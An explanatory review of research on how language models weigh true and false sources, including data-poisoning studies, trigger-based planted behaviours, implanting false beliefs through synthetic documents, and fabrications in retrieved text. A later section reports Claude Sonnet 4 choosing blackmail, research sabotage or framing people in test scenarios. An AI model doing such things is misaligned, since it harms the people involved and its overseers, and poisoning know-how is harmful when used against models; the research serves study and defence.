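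Next, they trained the model on statements about new aliases, without any questions and answers. Afterwards, it answered questions about a new alias better if the statement had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was larger in larger models. The model predicted the words of both kinds of statement equally well, so it had apparently memorised both but made more use of the reliable ones. When the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did even better with a tag it had never seen before than with the reliable tag, and this result remains unexplained.

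*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) varied how reliable the better of two sources was. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 imaginary chatbots. For 40 of them, the training text also contained unattributed descriptions that agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked GPT-3 to describe the remaining 20.

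| How often TechNews was right | How often the model agreed with TechNews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

When TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model agreed with it 92% of the time, which is closer to always agreeing with the more reliable source than to agreeing with it only as often as it was right. But this experiment tested only whether the model would repeat a description, not whether it could use one.

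Real publishers are harder to study because nobody controls what a commercial model has read about them. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) collected 20,871 claims reviewed by professional fact-checkers, such as the claim that scribbling on a banknote makes it invalid. They tested three sizes of Google's PaLM-2 on the claims with a clear verdict. Most of these were false, so they scored each model by averaging its accuracy on true claims with its accuracy on false ones. The smallest model scored 51%, about the same as guessing, and rejected 95% of the true claims. The largest scored 80%. It may have learned to recognise trustworthy publishers or simply remembered the fact-checks, and the test does not distinguish between the two.

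The 2023 experiments show that ordinary training can make a model sensitive to a source's track record. But PaLM-2 and GPT-3 are long out of date, and today's models may be more or less sensitive.

### When the falsehoods are consistent

Even if nothing in a text reveals its source, true statements might still have an advantage. A problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. A model can learn the rule that produces the right answers, but it has to memorise careless mistakes one by one.

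Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models on mathematics problems that appeared with both a right and a wrong solution. The obvious way to measure a model's preference is to ask whether it gives the right solution a higher probability than a wrong one, but this is misleading. Suppose half the solutions in a corpus are right and the other half are spread evenly over ten different mistakes. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies will favour the right solution over any one mistake by 50% to 5%. Krestnikov therefore compares the right solution with all the possible mistakes together:

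share of the right solution = P(right) ÷ (P(right) + P(all possible mistakes))

A model that only reproduces the text scores 50%. In the main experiment, a model with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 59% when the mistakes were random. The simpler comparison with a single mistake would have given 78%. Smaller models showed no preference for the right solutions, but this measure tends to underestimate them.

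When the mistakes all followed one false rule, the advantage disappeared. The right solutions scored 49%, and fell short of 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Models with up to three billion parameters gave similar results, about 57% against random mistakes and 49% against a consistent rule. Krestnikov also replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models that read equal amounts of the original and altered text did not favour the original.

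Models favour a consistent falsehood if it is also more common than the truth. The model gave the false solution a higher probability in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of comparisons when 80% did.

The one exception was a rule that added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. It did worse than the right solutions, which scored 56%, and Krestnikov does not know why. An earlier version of the paper had argued that models reject a false system more strongly the more complicated it is, but that result came from the misleading comparison and Krestnikov has withdrawn it. The outcome seems to depend on whether a model can predict the mistakes. In another experiment, a digit in the problem determined which mistake appeared, and the right solution's share fell to about 44%. The right solution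 was still more probable than the mistake that matched the digit, so the model may only have become less certain.

These results matter more for understanding than for isolated facts. Writers who misremember a date tend to get it wrong in different ways, so the true date has an advantage. But a false theory gives consistent answers, and thousands of writers may apply it in the same way. Someone learning astronomy from medieval books, for example, would find epicycles as predictable as the truth. Pretraining therefore seems to offer the least protection against the mistakes that would most harm understanding.

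However, Krestnikov's false rules did not compete with other evidence. In a real corpus, a false theory appears alongside observations and other theories that may contradict it, which might put it at a disadvantage even if it is internally consistent. Krestnikov leaves this open and makes no claims about commercial models.

Models may also learn what sounds true instead of what is true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests this by giving a model examples that are obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then having it judge claims whose truth or falsity is surprising. One such claim, that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, is true but sounds wrong. As pretraining continued, the models switched back and forth between tracking truth and tracking plausibility, so more training did not always make them better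 at telling the two apart.

### How a model can do better than its sources

A model that reproduces its sources exactly can't do better than the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Transcendence* for any set of sources that write equally often about every question. In the example of the town's history, the blind model gives the true answer 70% of the time, while source A gives it 95%.

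But people rarely use a model in this way. A setting called the temperature controls how a program chooses words from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program chooses each word with the probability the model gives it. Near 0, it almost always chooses the most probable word, which in effect takes a majority vote among the model's sources. If the true answer has a 70% probability on every question, the blind model at a low temperature is right nearly every time, more often than source A.

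Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated below a certain limit. At a low temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at around 1500. They call this "transcendence". Weak players often play reasonable moves until they blunder, and they blunder in different ways, so the most popular move is usually better than a typical player's choice. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions.

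A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, whereas random mistakes alone don't account for the difference between 1500 and 2000. Better players' moves in common positions also varied less, so voting had less to correct. Voting won't reveal a winning plan that no player in the games sees. The researchers say their results show that the model removes errors, not that it does new abstract reasoning.

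Condorcet's jury theorem explains why voting helps when errors are independent. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two other ways a model can do better than its sources. They tested all three using paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about an imaginary world, so that the models could not know the facts beforehand.

Each of 100 experts was right on only 20% of the facts, yet the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at the lowest temperature. Like the witnesses who rarely named the same wrong suspect, the experts seldom made the same mistake, so their errors averaged out.

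**Relying on specialists.** Voting fails when most people share a misconception, but a model can still learn the truth if those who know a subject write more about it. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 30% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that reproduces the text will be right 78% of the time on each subject. If each writes half the text on both subjects, the model will be right only 60% of the time. In the experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects.

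One expert might know only which country a woman was born in, and another only which currency that country uses. A model trained on text from both experts correctly answered 34% of questions that required combining such facts, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Its accuracy rose to over 60% when it was allowed to write out the intermediate step.

Combining facts is closest to understanding, since it resembles how the detective used reports from witnesses who could not explain the theft. But the experts in that experiment never wrote anything false, so it does not show how well a model can combine claims when some are false. A conclusion that depends on two claims will usually be wrong if either is false.

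Whether relying on specialists works also depends on who writes about the subject. It works for cryptography, which few people discuss without some training, but is less likely to work for diets or vaccines, which many people without expertise write about a great deal.

### Filtering and labelling the text

Developers can improve the balance by removing poor text before training. If they removed half of source B's pages from the town's history, the blind model's probability for the true answer would rise from 70% to 80%. Poor text does harm even if nothing in it is false, because it takes up training that could go to useful text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on text that was one-eighth biographies of invented people. The rest was biographies of so many other people that the models could not learn them. Adding this unlearnable text could reduce what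 the models stored from the useful eighth by a factor of 20. Much longer training recovered most of the loss.

A filter that scores the quality of writing does not check whether the writing is true, so a consistent falsehood in good prose can pass. Krestnikov adds that coordinated errors would escape filters that rely on errors being varied. Strict filtering may also remove some of the varied sources that averaging needs.

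Another option is to keep all the text and label the useful part. Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker in front of each useful biography, without telling the model what it meant. The loss fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of two, and with three times as much training it disappeared. The researchers suggest that website names could serve the same purpose in real corpora.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues tried this with ordinary web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They put the website's name before each page for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. On ten tests, the model did as well as one trained on 50% more text. Replacing the names with meaningless codes also worked, so the benefit came mainly from showing which pages belonged together rather than from what the names meant.

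The names also affected the model's answers. It answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the name of a trivia site, Fact Monster, came before them. It answered 53.6% correctly with the name of 4chan, a message board notorious for offensive posts, and 54.7% with no name. The example of the two sources predicts this result, since a model that can recognise sources will imitate whichever one the prompt suggests.

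Gao and colleagues also trained a model on only the top 70% of pages by quality score. This raised the average score from 55.7% to 56.0%, while training with website names raised it to 56.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to filtering, because the same quality score had already been used to remove the worst pages from all the text. They also trained each model only once.

Later studies disagree about which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that full web addresses let a model match ordinary training with 40% less text, but that quality scores and topic labels did not speed up learning. *Beyond URLs* (2025) finds that quality and topic labels help if they are detailed enough, though combining useful labels adds no further benefit. A detailed label, like a web address, probably helps because it picks out a small group of similar pages.

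Labels can also make a model worse at handling text that lacks them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) shows, using artificial languages, that models trained with labels were worse than other models at working out from a short passage what kind of text they were reading, but did about as well with a longer passage.

### What later training adds

After pretraining, developers train a model further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to questions. This can change which sources the model imitates. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early chatbot, on true answers to questions that many people get wrong, such as whether blood type affects personality. They then tested it on other questions from the same set that shared no facts with the training questions. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic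 judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Training on false answers instead reduced the automatic judge's figure to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not help, so the improvement did not come merely from practice in answering questions.

Part of the improvement may have come from the model learning to contradict the question, because many of the questions assume something false and "no" is often the right answer. On a different set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

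The arithmetic experiment suggests how such training could work. Just before the model answered, Joshi and colleagues could usually read both the true and the false answer from its internal state, whichever kind of writer it was imitating. If larger models also store both answers, later training only has to change which one they give, rather than teach them the truth about each subject.

This would also explain why a few examples are enough. Joshi and colleagues got the same improvement from a quarter of their training questions as from all of them. The examples may show the model which sources to believe, as one checked answer did for the reader with the guidebook, the newspaper and the neighbour. But if every source in the corpus makes the same mistake about a subject, the model has no true answer to switch to, and the trainers would have to supply one.

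## How well do language models resist fabricated text?

Honest mistakes are often scattered across many wrong answers, so the right answer can still be the most common one. Suppose a corpus contains 100 pages that say when a small town's bridge opened. Forty give the right year, and the other 60 are split evenly among twelve wrong years. A model that picks the most common answer will be right, even though most of the pages are wrong. If someone then posts 45 fabricated pages that all give the same false year, the right year's share falls only from 40% to 28%, but the false year is now the most common answer.

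To mislead a model about an event, a fabricator has to outnumber only the pages that give the truth about it, not the whole corpus. That might take millions of pages for a famous event and a handful for an obscure one. Fabricators can also imitate the style of reliable writers, which weakens the cues a model might use to tell sources apart. Mistakes and fabrications aren't always easy to distinguish, since honest writers copy one another's errors and careless liars contradict themselves, but a careful fabricator can make every page agree.

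### Planted text in training

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) simulated an attack on a popular collection of training text. Replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data (about one word in 100,000) with medical misinformation significantly increased the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, a New York medical centre. As a partial remedy, the researchers propose checking a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships.

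In a corpus of a trillion words, though, 0.001% is ten million words, which few people could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the amount of planted text has to grow with the corpus. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger ones proportionately more text. About 250 planted documents had much the same effect on all of them, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

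These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase, not to accept a false claim. Clean pages don't contain the phrase, so nothing in the corpus contradicts the planted documents, however much clean text there is. In contrast, a great many true pages contradict a false claim about vaccines. The medical study shows that false claims can also do harm, but not that a fixed number of pages would be enough on any subject. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar planted habit.

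However, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which adding clean text made bad examples more effective. In a harmless version, the researchers trained a small model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks the model to name a kind of bird and gets a name that went out of use long ago. When Michael then asked about other things, the model answered like someone from the 19th century 8% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users asked the same question and got modern names, the figure for Michael rose to 72%, while other users still rarely got such answers.

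Their explanation is that Michael's name and the question about birds always appear together in the original examples, so either could account for the old-fashioned answers. Training favours the question as the explanation, so the model changes little on other subjects. The clean examples show that questions about birds usually get modern answers, which leaves Michael's name as the explanation. In effect, the clean examples teach the model to recognise a source and imitate it. General text on other subjects did not do this in the bird experiment.

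A developer who tested the 600 examples on their own would have thought them almost harmless. But Clarke and colleagues trained only small models, after pretraining, so it is unclear how often this happens when a large model learns from the web.

### Documents that assert an invented fact

Safety researchers sometimes want a model to accept something false, for instance that nobody is testing it. One method is to train it on documents written as if the falsehood were true. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues used this method to implant 24 false facts, normally one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter model. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, rather than about 350°F. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 machine-written documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

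The researchers then tested whether the model used the false fact in tasks that didn't mention it. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining equipment. For most of the false facts, the model's answers were usually consistent with the false claim.

Most of the false facts also persisted when the model was challenged. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the fact for four turns, and the trained model often produced counterarguments using details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning made little difference. One reasoning model mentioned that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

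Models' acceptance of false claims was more fragile when the claims contradicted basic science. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But it called the law false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with the same number of paraphrases of one account, the model did about as well on direct questions about the false fact but much worse at applying it to related questions. Documents also worked better when they stated the fact plainly and did not contradict one another. Attributing them to well-known people and institutions made no difference. This is compatible with the experiments in which models made more use of statements with a reliable tag, because those models had seen one tag prove right and another prove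 wrong, whereas here all the invented documents agreed.

A fabricator may therefore get a model to repeat a falsehood by repeating one sentence, but can get it to reason with the falsehood by writing recipes, safety manuals and equipment catalogues around it. The model can then apply the falsehood to new cases, which Alice could not do even with a true claim. However, the training concentrated on a single claim and included no documents defending the truth. The experiments show how widely a model can apply a falsehood it has absorbed, but not how easily the falsehood would prevail over the truth in an ordinary corpus.

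In the same experiments, a false statement in the prompt often affected related tasks too, but the model was more likely to abandon it when challenged than a false statement it had been trained on. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to remove this difference in a smaller model. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact placed before each document, so that it would accept any new fact placed there. It learned to do so on simple questions, but when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, it abandoned the fact more often than models trained on documents about that fact alone.

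Those models had a different weakness in that they became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the Ondari River, a name made up for the test. A false fact can thus damage a model's judgment about unrelated matters.

### Text written by machines

Language models now write a good deal of the text on the web, and developers also use them to produce training text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports factual errors in 1.8% of real documents and 15.1% of machine-written ones. The rate for machine-written documents fell to 8.7% when the researchers started from a larger body of real text.

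These errors are unintentional, but they may be as consistent as fabrications, because a model that has learned the wrong date may repeat it on a thousand pages.

Researchers disagree about whether training on machine-written text makes later models worse. Those who think it does argue that rare material gradually disappears. Suppose each model writes the whole corpus for its successor, and an obscure fact appears at random on an average of three pages. There is about a 5% chance (e⁻³) that it appears on none, in which case no later model can learn it from the corpus. Over enough generations, most obscure facts would vanish.

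Optimists reply that developers can keep the older human pages when they add machine-written ones, so the fact stays in the corpus. Developers can also check what they add. This is a good answer to the worry about lost facts, but it is less reassuring about errors. Pages that repeat a model's mistake can still outnumber the correct ones, as the 45 new pages did in the bridge example.

### Fabrications that a model reads while answering

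Many models also search the web as they answer, so they may retrieve fabrications that were not in their training text. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined how well models ignore bad sources among the documents they are given. The researchers invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, and generated documents about them in the style of sources ranging from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. They gave every document a web address or other source label and told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

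The table shows how often three models failed when the bad source was fan fiction.

| Task and failure | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the story has the answer, and the model repeats it instead of saying "I don't know" | 99.8% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| The story contradicts *Britannica*, and the model does not give *Britannica*'s answer | 24.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| The model writes a summary from both, and a detail from the story gets in | 29.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

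OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose *Britannica* over the story when they conflicted, so it could tell which source was better. But it repeated the story when nothing contradicted it. When asked directly, all the models could say which sources were more trustworthy, but none kept the untrustworthy ones out of its summaries completely.

One of Gemini's failures shows how this can happen. Its reasoning included the point that fan fiction is creative writing and needs corroboration. Gemini found none, but its draft described the agency as possibly running grant programmes, and its final summary named the "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which existed only in the story. People who knew they were reading fiction, and had been warned about errors in it, made similar mistakes.

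Searching for more sources would expose many fabrications, but models may not do it. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built a small imaginary internet of 15,476 articles and put one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. Several independent articles usually supported the truth, and GPT-5 could search without limit. However, its average number of searches and page views rose only from 6.45 to 6.61. A small group of people using the same search tool were right 98% of the time without the false article and 93% with it.

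Finding more pages helps only if the model can tell independent sources from copies. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting tables about invented people and things. Most gave more weight to governments and newspapers than to individuals. But when the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 favoured it over a government's. When the table appeared once, with two users named as its sources, the models still favoured the government's. So the repeated text swayed them, not the number of sources. Telling models to ignore repetition reduced the effect somewhat. Further training of one small model, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, reduced it by up to 79%.

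Models can also give weight to worthless advice. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added remarks such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions. In small versions of Qwen and Gemma, these remarks raised the odds of the dog's answer at least sevenfold on average, enough to raise an option's probability from 25% to about 71%.

They also told the models how accurate an adviser was, which makes it possible to calculate the right response. Suppose a question has four options, and the adviser is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. The adviser names an option with probability *r* if it is right, and (1 − *r*)/3 if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the advice should multiply the odds on that option by

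3*r* ÷ (1 − *r*).

If *r* is 25%, the multiplier is 1, so the advice should make no difference. If *r* is 5%, the multiplier is 0.16, so the advice should count heavily against the suggested answer. Both models moved towards the suggested answer when the stated accuracy was 25%, and even when it was zero. The multiplier should be about 360 times as large for an adviser who is right 95% of the time as for one who is right 5% of the time, but it was only about 4.3 times as large for Qwen and 1.5 times for Gemma.

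The models became less likely to choose an option when told that a professor thought it was wrong. They could follow a plain denial like this, but did not work out what an adviser's poor record implied. Describing the adviser as a malicious actor trying to mislead them made the adviser's suggestion less influential, but it still made them slightly more likely to choose the suggested answer.

It is unclear how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do on any of these tests. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer the leading models, and Guo and colleagues tested only models with roughly two to four billion parameters. Models that reason before answering did better on the SMeL Test than those that don't, which is some reason to expect progress. Increased size alone is a weaker reason, since the larger open models in that test were often no better than smaller ones from the same family.

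## Does a model trained on such text understand what it has read?

People pick up errors from novels, and a reader who is easy to fool can still understand a good textbook, so a model that repeats fan fiction as fact may still understand some of what it has read. It is unclear, though, whether "reading" is the right word for what happens when an algorithm trains a model on text.

### Is training a kind of testimony?

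Most of a model's corpus is testimony, because people wrote it to tell one another things, but it does not follow that anyone is telling the model anything. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model to predict the words better, and the model does not meet a speaker, judge whether anyone is sincere or decide whom to trust.

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a system to an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. The octopus learns to predict the islanders' messages and tries to impersonate one of them, but it has never seen either island. They concluded that its replies are unconnected to what the islanders are discussing. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, retells the story but leaves the dispute about meaning open and asks how errors get corrected. If a chemist weighs a sample wrongly and later corrects the record, a model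 trained on the record inherits the correction. After training ends, a new discovery can change the model's answers only if the model is connected to something like a search engine, a sensor or a program that runs its code.

Training on text mostly fails to meet Hazlett's conditions for a testimonial exchange. A model usually has no record of which page a fact came from, so it cannot refer a sceptic to the writer. When researchers told a model that they had just trained it on something false, it often kept defending the false claim. Although no speaker has asked for the model's trust, something like trust can still develop, because models make more use of statements from a source with a good track record.

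*Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) suggests treating each sentence in a corpus as a sample from a "collective world model", which a society builds from its members' experience. On this view, training a language model means inferring that collective model from many people's partial accounts, none of them written for the language model.

The arguments against testimonial understanding concern whether a speaker can pass on a grasp of how things are connected. Even pessimists accept that people can work out such connections from what others have written. A model that understood its corpus would have gained its understanding this way, so these arguments don't settle whether models understand.

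### Do the reasons have to be the model's own?

Hila applies reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. If language models reliably pass on information that other people have worked out the reasons for, they have what Ernest Sosa calls animal knowledge, which requires a reliable process but no awareness of why it is reliable. Hila thinks they lack reflective knowledge, because they have no access to what makes their answers well founded. They also cannot check their answers against the world, since people choose their training data. Tools that explained a model's workings would not help, because they would give the reasons to the people using them rather than to the model.

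Hila also says that a model's epistemic performance is only as good as its data. This is too strong, since chess models trained on weak players' games have outplayed those players. But a model could surpass its sources without understanding why its answers are right.

One reply draws on Morita, who argues that we judge whether someone knows something by how she came to believe it, and whether she understands it by what she has become able to do. As evidence, Morita points out that many philosophers find it plausible that a lucky learner understands something without knowing it. This evidence is weak, because ordinary people in the experiments on lucky readers treated knowledge and understanding much alike. If the distinction is right, though, it doesn't matter that other people supplied a model's reasons, as long as the model can use them. We could then test part of Hila's complaint by checking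 whether a model can explain why an answer is right and notice when the reason does not apply.

### Inferring what no document states

Language models easily follow explanations and put them in other words, which are two of the six abilities on Hills's list. But Alice could rephrase her textbook too, and only a new case revealed what she lacked. It is hard to be sure that a case is new to a model. Its answer that water is polar, for example, may have appeared thousands of times in its training text.

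In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could work out facts that no single document stated. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on distances between known cities and a place called only "City 50337", which was Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added random errors to the distances. They disguised four other cities in the same way. When asked which city a number stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time. It could also often pick out the local food, even when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

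The errors did little harm because they did not favor any particular wrong answer. If every document had given distances from Brussels instead, the documents would have been just as consistent with one another, and the model would presumably have answered "Brussels".

In another experiment, models were trained on the results of individual tosses of biased coins. A learner needs at least 122 tosses to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The models were poor at stating the bias, but those trained on the 80% coin gave "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. The researchers used this difference to identify which coin 22 of 24 models had been trained on.

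The models were also given inputs and outputs of hidden mathematical functions. They could write down most of the simple ones, such as *x* + 14, and work out an input from its output. They had more trouble with complicated functions, and they beat the baseline by only six percentage points when they had to apply one function after another.

Treutlein and colleagues call models' ability to infer unstated facts unreliable, though GPT-4 was better at it than GPT-3.5, and both models are now old. Their training documents were also all about the task, whereas in an ordinary corpus the clues to an unstated fact are scattered among billions of irrelevant pages.

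### Learning a rule from wrong answers

Random errors in a distance leave it roughly right, but other experiments have used training answers that are simply false. Many of these experiments use clock arithmetic, where numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. On a clock with 97 hours, 60 + 50 = 13. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that a small network can memorise its training examples and, much later in training, begin to get unseen ones right. They called this "grokking".

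Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained networks on half of such an addition table after replacing 35% of the answers with random ones. Without anything to discourage memorising, a network memorised the false answers and still got nearly all the unseen sums right. When the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large internal values that discourages memorising, the network gave the true answer even to sums for which it had seen only a false one. Its score on its training examples fell to about 65%, because its correct answers did not match the false ones in the training data.

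In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained a network on sums on a 113-hour clock, with 80% of the answers wrong. This time the memorised errors spoiled the network's answers to new sums. But when the researchers kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each unit of the network, it got almost every new sum right, so it had learned the rule even though the errors had masked it.

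A model can learn a rule from examples that are mostly false if the errors are spread over many wrong answers. Here the true rule fits 20% of the examples. A rule that gets every sum wrong fits only about 0.7%, because the errors are spread evenly over the 112 wrong answers to each sum. The customs official in Angluin and Laird's model could not learn from mostly false examples, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

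This network probably doesn't have the ability Hills describes, because researchers have to edit it before it can answer correctly. The networks Doshi and colleagues trained with weight decay are better candidates.

To study how models memorise errors, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small language models to add four-digit numbers, with 5% of the training answers wrong. After 4,000 training steps, a model correctly answered nearly all the sums that had false answers in the training data, although it had never seen the correct ones. It began to learn the false answers only after about 5,000 steps. Even then, the researchers could read the correct first digit from a middle layer about half the time, before the last layer replaced it.

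In another task, Du and colleagues asked questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", which require a model to identify the mentor first. When the researchers removed the mentor from the model's internal state, it also became worse at recalling false answers it had memorised, which it could in principle have recalled without identifying the mentor. So its recall of the errors depended on its reasoning rather than on a separate list.

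The errors in all these experiments were random, but Krestnikov found that small models show no general preference for the truth when every false answer follows one rule.

### Looking inside the model

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use evidence about how models work internally to argue that some of them understand. They hold that understanding consists in seeing connections, and they distinguish connections among appearances of one thing, among facts, and between facts and the principle that unites them.

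Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, connects different appearances of the Golden Gate Bridge. The same pattern of activity responds to the bridge in English text, in other languages and in pictures. When researchers set this pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.

Some evidence comes from a small model trained only on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which one move can flip many discs. The model never saw a board or the rules, but it produced legal moves even in games that followed an opening its makers had left out of the training text. Researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its internal activity. When they changed its record of a single disc, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Near the end of a game, however, it seemed to rely less on this record and more on shortcuts.

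Clock arithmetic provides the example of a principle. Researchers worked out how one network adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, on a clock with 113 hours. It treats each number as a rotation and gives every possible answer *c* a score, roughly by adding up

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) ÷ 113)

for five values of *k*. Each term is greatest when *c* is correct. With *k* = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998 instead of 1, which is too close to be safe. With a larger *k*, such as 40, it would score −0.61. The larger values also favour some answers that are far off, but these score badly for other values of *k*, so only the correct answer does well on all five.

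Beckmann and Queloz think this network meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. But a pocket calculator also gets new sums right, and few people would say that it understands addition. Unlike the calculator, the network learned its method from examples, but anyone who judges understanding only by abilities, as Morita recommends, cannot appeal to that difference. The network also lacks some abilities on Hills's list, since it can neither explain a sum nor follow someone else's explanation.

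Language models can do both, but it is harder to tell what their answers depend on. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work side by side, from memorised text to general methods. Researchers found one mechanism that correctly identifies whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whatever the premises are about. Other mechanisms, which respond to the content, often override it, so the model has the right method but does not reliably apply it to strange cases. For example, models are less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than one that all apples are fruits.

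Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a model's success on many questions cannot show whether it relies on general principles or on a large collection of shortcuts. They accept that people use shortcuts too, but think people can notice and override them. People do not always manage this. For example, students who no longer blamed the paint and gas for the warehouse fire still used them to explain the smoke.

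### Training on reasons

If models can learn general methods, it should matter whether their training text gives reasons or only correct answers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this with ethical behaviour at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could achieve a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did such things 22% of the time on average. They then compared several kinds of further training, with amounts measured in tokens.

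| Further training | Amount | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that discuss the reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped only a little until they included reasons. Training on advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the tests, even though the advice was always about a dilemma that a person faced. The model trained on advice also did best overall in a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on situations like the tests improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in audits that it had not targeted.

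Claude drafted the advice in each example and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, so the advice format alone was not enough. Something other than reasons may also have helped. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

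We would expect this pattern if reasons let a model handle new cases, as they let Bob handle the flat ammonia molecule. But the tests measured what the model did, and the model might have acquired a generally better character without grasping why any particular act was wrong. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

### Answers that a program can check

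Since 2025, AI systems have proved mathematical results that were in no text, and nobody knew of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture until Claude Fable 5 found one. A system that could only repeat its sources could not have done this. At least in mathematics, these results make out of date Beckmann and Queloz's 2025 claim that models usually struggled to discover a new principle while answering a question.

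Not all of a model's abilities come from reading, however. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The model makes many attempts, the program marks them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and Kutasov and colleagues note that AI companies have greatly expanded it.

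Suppose that 98 pages out of 100 solve a kind of problem by the same mistaken method. A model that has only read them will use the correct method about 2% of the time. If it then practises with a checker that rewards correct answers, and each round doubles the odds of the correct method, it will use that method about 95% of the time after ten rounds. The checker's results don't depend on how many pages are wrong, so practice can correct even the consistent errors that reading leaves in place. But the checker has nothing to reward unless the model sometimes gets the answer right, and the model's first useful attempts come from what it has read.

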